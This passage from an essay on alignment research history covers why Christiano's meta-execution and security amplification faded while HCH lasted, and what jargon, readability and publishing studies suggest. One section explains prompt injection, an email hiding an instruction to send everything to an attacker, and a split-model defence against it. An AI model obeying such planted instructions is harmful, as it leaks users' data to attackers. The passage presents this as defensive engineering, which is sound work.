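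Language models may also have drawn attention away from the older ideas, because developers could train useful assistants directly on human ratings, without a tree of workers, and had plenty of real systems to study. This explanation is plausible, but neither person in the later exchange under the security amplification post gave it, and Christiano explained his own move in terms of the limits of amplification.

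Low scores on this forum are poor evidence that readers couldn't follow a text. Of Christiano's 17 posts on the list, only one has fewer points than the posts on meta-execution and security amplification, and Zhu's FAQ has about six times as many points as either. This is consistent with readers wanting to understand amplification but finding the original essays difficult. However, Christiano's link to the 2018 paper on iterated amplification has only 29 points and one comment, even though the paper had experiments, an ordinary academic structure and professional co-authors.

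Christiano took seriously the possibility that confusion could cause harm. Someone asked him to imagine that, a century from now, his research had turned out to be bad for the world, and to explain what had happened. One of his answers was that the field might seem "a confused mess with sloppy standards in part because of my influence". The question was hypothetical, so he wasn't admitting that this harm had occurred. He also acknowledged "a big gap" between the ideas he had written up and those he wanted to write up, which shows that his public writing still lagged behind his thinking two years after the essays ended.

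The dates best fit the explanation that he moved to other work, and his own account suggests that he did so because of the limits of amplification. Poor documentation probably mattered more afterwards, when anyone who wanted to continue the work had to reconstruct both the proposal and why he had lost confidence in the method.

### Why HCH lasted

HCH, an idea Christiano named in 2016, has its own tag page on LessWrong. The description is mostly his original definition, and one reader complained that it seemed to stop in the middle. Users still applied the tag to new posts over at least four years, including one on whether weak HCH can solve problems that take exponential time, Wentworth's criticism of splitting up problems, Charbel-Raphaël's beginners' guide, and a post on using information markets to train AI.

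HCH stayed in discussion even though people disagreed about what it meant, so unclear writing can't be enough to make an idea drop out. But HCH did have some advantages in presentation. Its post takes about a minute to read, compared with five for meta-execution and 13 for security amplification, and its name is memorable. Yudkowsky suggested the recursive acronym, and Christiano, who had already discussed many versions of the process, adopted it because he found the idea easier to think about "with a nice handle".

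It probably mattered more that HCH is an ideal and meta-execution is a method. Theorists and critics can use HCH without having a way to build it, but researchers have much less use for meta-execution once its inventor says it isn't enough on its own.

### Pointers in newer systems

Engineers have since built systems that resemble parts of meta-execution. Recursive language models, a design from 2025, keep a very long text outside the model's immediate input. The model writes code to look at selected parts of the text and can call copies of itself to work on them. Pointers play a similar role in meta-execution. The newer design is mainly meant to handle inputs too long for a model to read well at once, so it is closer to capability amplification than to security amplification.

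Some defences against prompt injection come closer to the security idea. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI assistant to follow. One defence splits the assistant into a model that reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and a planning model that can use tools but receives only a label in place of the text.

Suppose a user wants an email summarized and the summary sent to a colleague. The planning model requests the summary, receives the label [summary], and passes that label to the mail program with the colleague's address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to send everything to an attacker, the instruction never reaches the planning model. The reading model might still write a false summary, because it processes the whole message. Meta-execution was more ambitious, since it was supposed to keep every worker from seeing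 a dangerous message in full.

These similarities don't show that the engineers got the idea from Christiano. Programmers routinely pass references to data without opening it, and his own scheme borrowed from functional programming. But the engineers may have drawn on his posts even if a paper on their system doesn't cite them.

The builders of the email assistant can also define failure more easily. They can decide in advance that the assistant must not send private messages to strangers, then count how often attackers make it do so. Christiano had no comparable list of forbidden results for the persuasive arguments he wanted to guard against.

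## What studies of jargon and publishing show

Psychologists have given people the same material with and without jargon, and other researchers have compared the vocabulary of millions of papers with how often scientists cite them. These results apply only indirectly to Christiano's posts, because most readers in the experiments weren't researchers and most of the papers come from other sciences. Nobody can directly test how the years after 2016 would have gone with clearer posts.

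### When definitions don't help

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher, and her colleagues asked 650 adults to read three paragraphs, one each about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bio-printing. According to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), about half got versions with jargon. One sentence about a surgical robot referred to "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction". In the plain version, programming made the robot's movements more precise and less shaky. Half of the jargon group could also hold the mouse over a difficult term to see the plain wording.

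People who read jargon found the paragraphs harder, felt less interested in science and thought themselves less qualified to discuss it, whether or not they could look up definitions of the terms. Shulman thinks the words themselves signal to readers that they don't belong. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), an earlier paper on the same participants, found that jargon also made people harder to persuade, more worried about risks and less willing to support the technology.

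The university's account gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Readers also had to choose to open a definition, so the experiment tested the effect of offering definitions, not of reading them. Even so, it suggests that a glossary may not bring back discouraged newcomers. The finding is less relevant to professionals. Shulman considers jargon appropriate among scientists, and the phrase "iterated amplification" was very unlikely to convince DeepMind's researchers that alignment wasn't for them.

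Jargon can also make a poor explanation more attractive. In 2025, Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, reported nine experiments with 6,698 people. One of their topics was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was simply that crushing candy can produce light. The jargon version mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, but it left out the same steps. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote minimal and complete explanations, and either added jargon to each or replaced some of the plain text with it. Average ratings were mostly between 3 and 5, and jargon changed them by these amounts:

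| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing text | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less could be chance. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made none of the explanations easier to understand. Readers noticed the gap in a plain circular explanation but assumed that an unfamiliar term filled it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect. After people tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly.

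Something similar may have happened with meta-execution. Donovan asked what the "level of indirection" was for, but other readers could easily have assumed that the phrase gave the reason. If so, the jargon may have protected the idea from criticism as well as putting people off. This extrapolates from laypeople to researchers, who should be better at spotting a missing step in their own subject.

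*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* reports a survey in which 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon. Plainer writing improved readers' opinion of the author's integrity and benevolence. The researchers couldn't reproduce the harms that others had attributed to avoiding jargon, such as making readers too sure of themselves or reducing the author's authority.

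### Citations point in both directions

Evidence on how scientists respond to jargon comes mostly from citation counts, because nobody assigns jargon to published papers at random. Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola calculated the share of specialist terms in the titles and abstracts of more than 21,000 papers on caves. Papers with more jargon received fewer citations, according to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021). None of the papers with over 450 citations had jargon in the title, and in almost all of them jargon made up less than 1% of the abstract.

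Martínez and Mammola proposed that jargon makes a paper less likely to be cited, but a narrow topic could explain both the jargon and the low citation count. For example, a paper on the hearing of one species of cave cricket needs specialist words and has a small audience, however well its author writes.

A much larger comparison found no general penalty. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, analysed 12.0 million abstracts from 19 fields. They scored how specific a word $t$ is to a field $f$ by comparing how common it is there with how common it is overall:

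$$\mathcal{T}_f(t) = \frac{\log\big(P(t \mid f)/P(t)\big)}{-\log P(t, f)}$$

A score of 1 means the word and the field always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Lucy and her co-authors counted anything above 0.1 as jargon. They also used a language model to separate the meanings of common words and scored each meaning the same way. "Bias", for example, can be a voltage, a prejudice or a statistical error. Both scores are useful here because "HCH" is a specialist word, whereas "agent", "security" and "amplification" are ordinary words with special meanings.

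Specialist words were associated with fewer citations in nine fields and more in six, with no clear relationship in the other four. Words with special meanings were associated with more citations in 14 fields and fewer in three. In computer science, the coefficients were −0.87 for specialist words and 0.71 for words with special meanings. In a model of this type, an abstract with ten percentage points more specialist words would have about 8% fewer citations ($e^{-0.087} \approx 0.92$), and one with ten points more words with special meanings would have about 7% more ($e^{0.071} \approx 1.07$). In mathematics, both kinds of jargon were associated with more citations.

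Lucy and colleagues found more consistent results when they looked at which subfields cited each paper. They measured how many subfields cited it, how evenly the citations were spread among them and how different those subfields were from each other. In all 19 fields, papers with more specialist words were cited by a narrower range of subfields. They controlled for factors such as the number of authors and the journal's usual citation rate, but describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

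This pattern resembles the contrast between debate, which used the standard terms of complexity theory, and meta-execution, whose vocabulary Christiano mostly put together himself. But debate also suited the theorists' existing tools, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the vocabulary made the difference.

### Papers are getting harder to read

If hard writing stopped research, science should have slowed down by now. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, examined 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, mostly in biology and medicine, published between 1881 and 2015. One of their two measures was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

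$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A text that scores 100 suits a child of ten or eleven, and one that scores below 30 suits a college graduate. Adjusted for differences between journals, scores fell by about 0.19 points a year, or roughly ten points between 1960 and 2015. The share of abstracts that scored below zero rose from 14% to 22% over the same period.

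Papers with more authors were harder to read, but readability scores fell regardless of the number of authors. Subjects have also become more technical, but that can't be the whole explanation, because general words such as "furthermore" and "novel" also became more common. The trend may not hold everywhere. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* reports no significant effect of publication year, though 100 papers is a small sample for detecting such a gradual change.

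Biology and medicine made a great deal of progress while their abstracts became harder to read. They might have made more with better prose, but a large field can clearly progress despite difficult writing. It has textbooks, courses and nearby colleagues to make up for it. Security amplification had one main author and few of these supports.

Formulas like this one also fail to measure what made Christiano's ideas hard. The sentence "Hugh asks a machine that answers as Hugh would if he had the machine" has 14 words and 17 syllables, so it scores about 90, close to the level for a ten-year-old. Yet it contains the circular definition at the centre of HCH. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues acknowledge that readability formulas do not account for the complexity of ideas or the coherence of a text.

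They also cite an experiment in which academics understood more readable versions of scientific abstracts better than the originals. This is more relevant to Christiano's readers than the experiments on laypeople, since it shows that wording affects experts' understanding too. It doesn't show whether better understanding changes what experts choose to work on.

### Where alignment researchers publish

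For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their work. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The team concluded that researchers' preference for fast exchange had made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main place for sharing research.

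HCH and meta-execution therefore belonged to the part of the field that academics were least likely to come across. But theory is also harder to test than applied work, and fewer people have the background for it, so the split between the forum and arXiv can't show how much the place of publication mattered.

Researchers told David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, that they stayed out of academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* repeats these reasons from a post Krueger wrote in 2023. It also reports complaints from language-technology researchers that newcomers from the safety community "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. This evidence comes from interviews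 and anecdotes, and nobody has counted the duplicated work.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined forecasting, safety research, prize competitions and a fourth site that includes web forums. On their account, a forum distributes papers, recruits people and gives them a common outlook. That would help explain why regular readers could follow vocabulary that puzzled outsiders, but the study examined the community's influence, not how well its members understood one another.

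When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a reader found them "fairly hard to read" and couldn't identify the main point, which suggests that published academic work can be unclear to forum readers too.

More recent work has moved into academic venues. Annotators for *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) read 790 titles and abstracts from the main archive of language-technology papers and found that 497 focused on alignment. They needed an "underspecified" label for abstracts that didn't make clear what the system should be aligned with. Peer reviewers had accepted those papers, so Christiano's trouble with the word "alignment" also occurs outside blogs.

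### The case for forums

Researchers can share work faster on forums than through conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. According to the same article, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also host detailed, good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

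Online forums can bring in outsiders. Nguyen, for example, published a newcomer's account of amplification on LessWrong, with Christiano's comments. According to Rice, the Alignment Forum's founders wanted to help new researchers join the field as well as give established ones a place to talk. But the Alignment Forum is more selective than LessWrong. Applicants need existing members to trust their work, and a job in alignment isn't enough.

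Most importantly for ideas like Christiano's, researchers can post unfinished work on a forum. A journal would probably have rejected the security amplification post, and Christiano might never have published it if he had waited until he could define bad behaviour. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in a forum post, and theorists still took it up.

*Against EA community received wisdom* defends peer review because almost every academic discipline has adopted it and governments rely on it. That is a reason to trust reviewed results more than a post with many upvotes, but a weaker reason to review early ideas, because a reviewer's main job is to judge finished papers.

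### Paying for better explanations

In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) blames burnout for most of the journal Distill's trouble and finds no successor to it. Each Distill article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. Oderinwale suggests reusable templates and shared editing to reduce the work, and wants projects to measure how much their explanations improve comprehension, partly to persuade funders. Letting readers contribute may not achieve much on its own, since most papers on alphaXiv, a site for commenting on papers, have no comments.

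*Research Debt* argues that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. The founders of Distill doubted that less skilled people could take over this work. Nguyen's story about Kim is a partial counterexample, since a newcomer wrote it.

In 2022 John Wentworth appealed for more explainers in a post called "Call For Distillers". The post has 56 points on the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, which collects such work. The page also lists later explainers of research agendas, including shard theory and natural abstractions. These may not have been responses to Wentworth's appeal, since explainers of infra-Bayesianism and the Solomonoff prior came out before it. None of the first 15 titles on the page mentions HCH or amplification.

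Another remedy is to put forum posts on arXiv. Oderinwale notes that academic search engines favour PDFs in scholarly journals, which makes research on web pages harder to find. Converting a post can take a lot of work, as Rice's 89 hours show. arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month since October 2026, so one person would need seven months to upload Christiano's 14 posts, even if they were already converted.

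The most ambitious attempt is a new journal. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. An earlier post, *An alignment journal features and policies*, says that online distribution is extremely rapid and a few papers get deep scrutiny, but that feedback is "extremely uneven and illegible" and work outside the most popular posts often gets no thorough expert review. Security amplification is a good example of such work.

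The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the review with every paper. Its first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, describes these summaries as abstracts written by the reviewers. A reviewer who has to explain a paper in their own words may notice a gap they would otherwise have missed, much as the participants did in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment. Christiano and Irving are both on the advisory board. One of the first papers under review is about a problem close to Christiano's, namely that having AI agents review another AI agent raises the same alignment problem again.

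The journal is too new to have produced evidence of its effects. Its editors could run a simple test by giving readers a paper with or without the reviewer's summary, chosen at random, and asking them to apply the paper's main idea to a new case. No one seems to have run such a test on an alignment explainer.

AI systems can now explain a paper on request, which removes much of the labour that exhausted Distill's volunteers, but it isn't clear that they make scientific writing easier to read overall. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* compares 167,669 abstracts by the country of the first author. Readability rose slightly until October 2023, then fell by 0.095 points a month for authors in English-speaking countries and 0.304 points a month for authors elsewhere. AI writing tools plausibly caused the decline, since they had spread over the previous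 year and are especially useful to people writing in a second language, but the timing alone can't establish that they did.

Language models sometimes turn a qualified claim into a general one when they summarise scientific texts. In Christiano's posts, the qualifications are often the most important part. If a reader asked a model to summarise the security amplification post, the summary could describe meta-execution clearly but omit the note that it can't work on its own. A newcomer, unlike someone who knew the original, probably wouldn't notice the omission.
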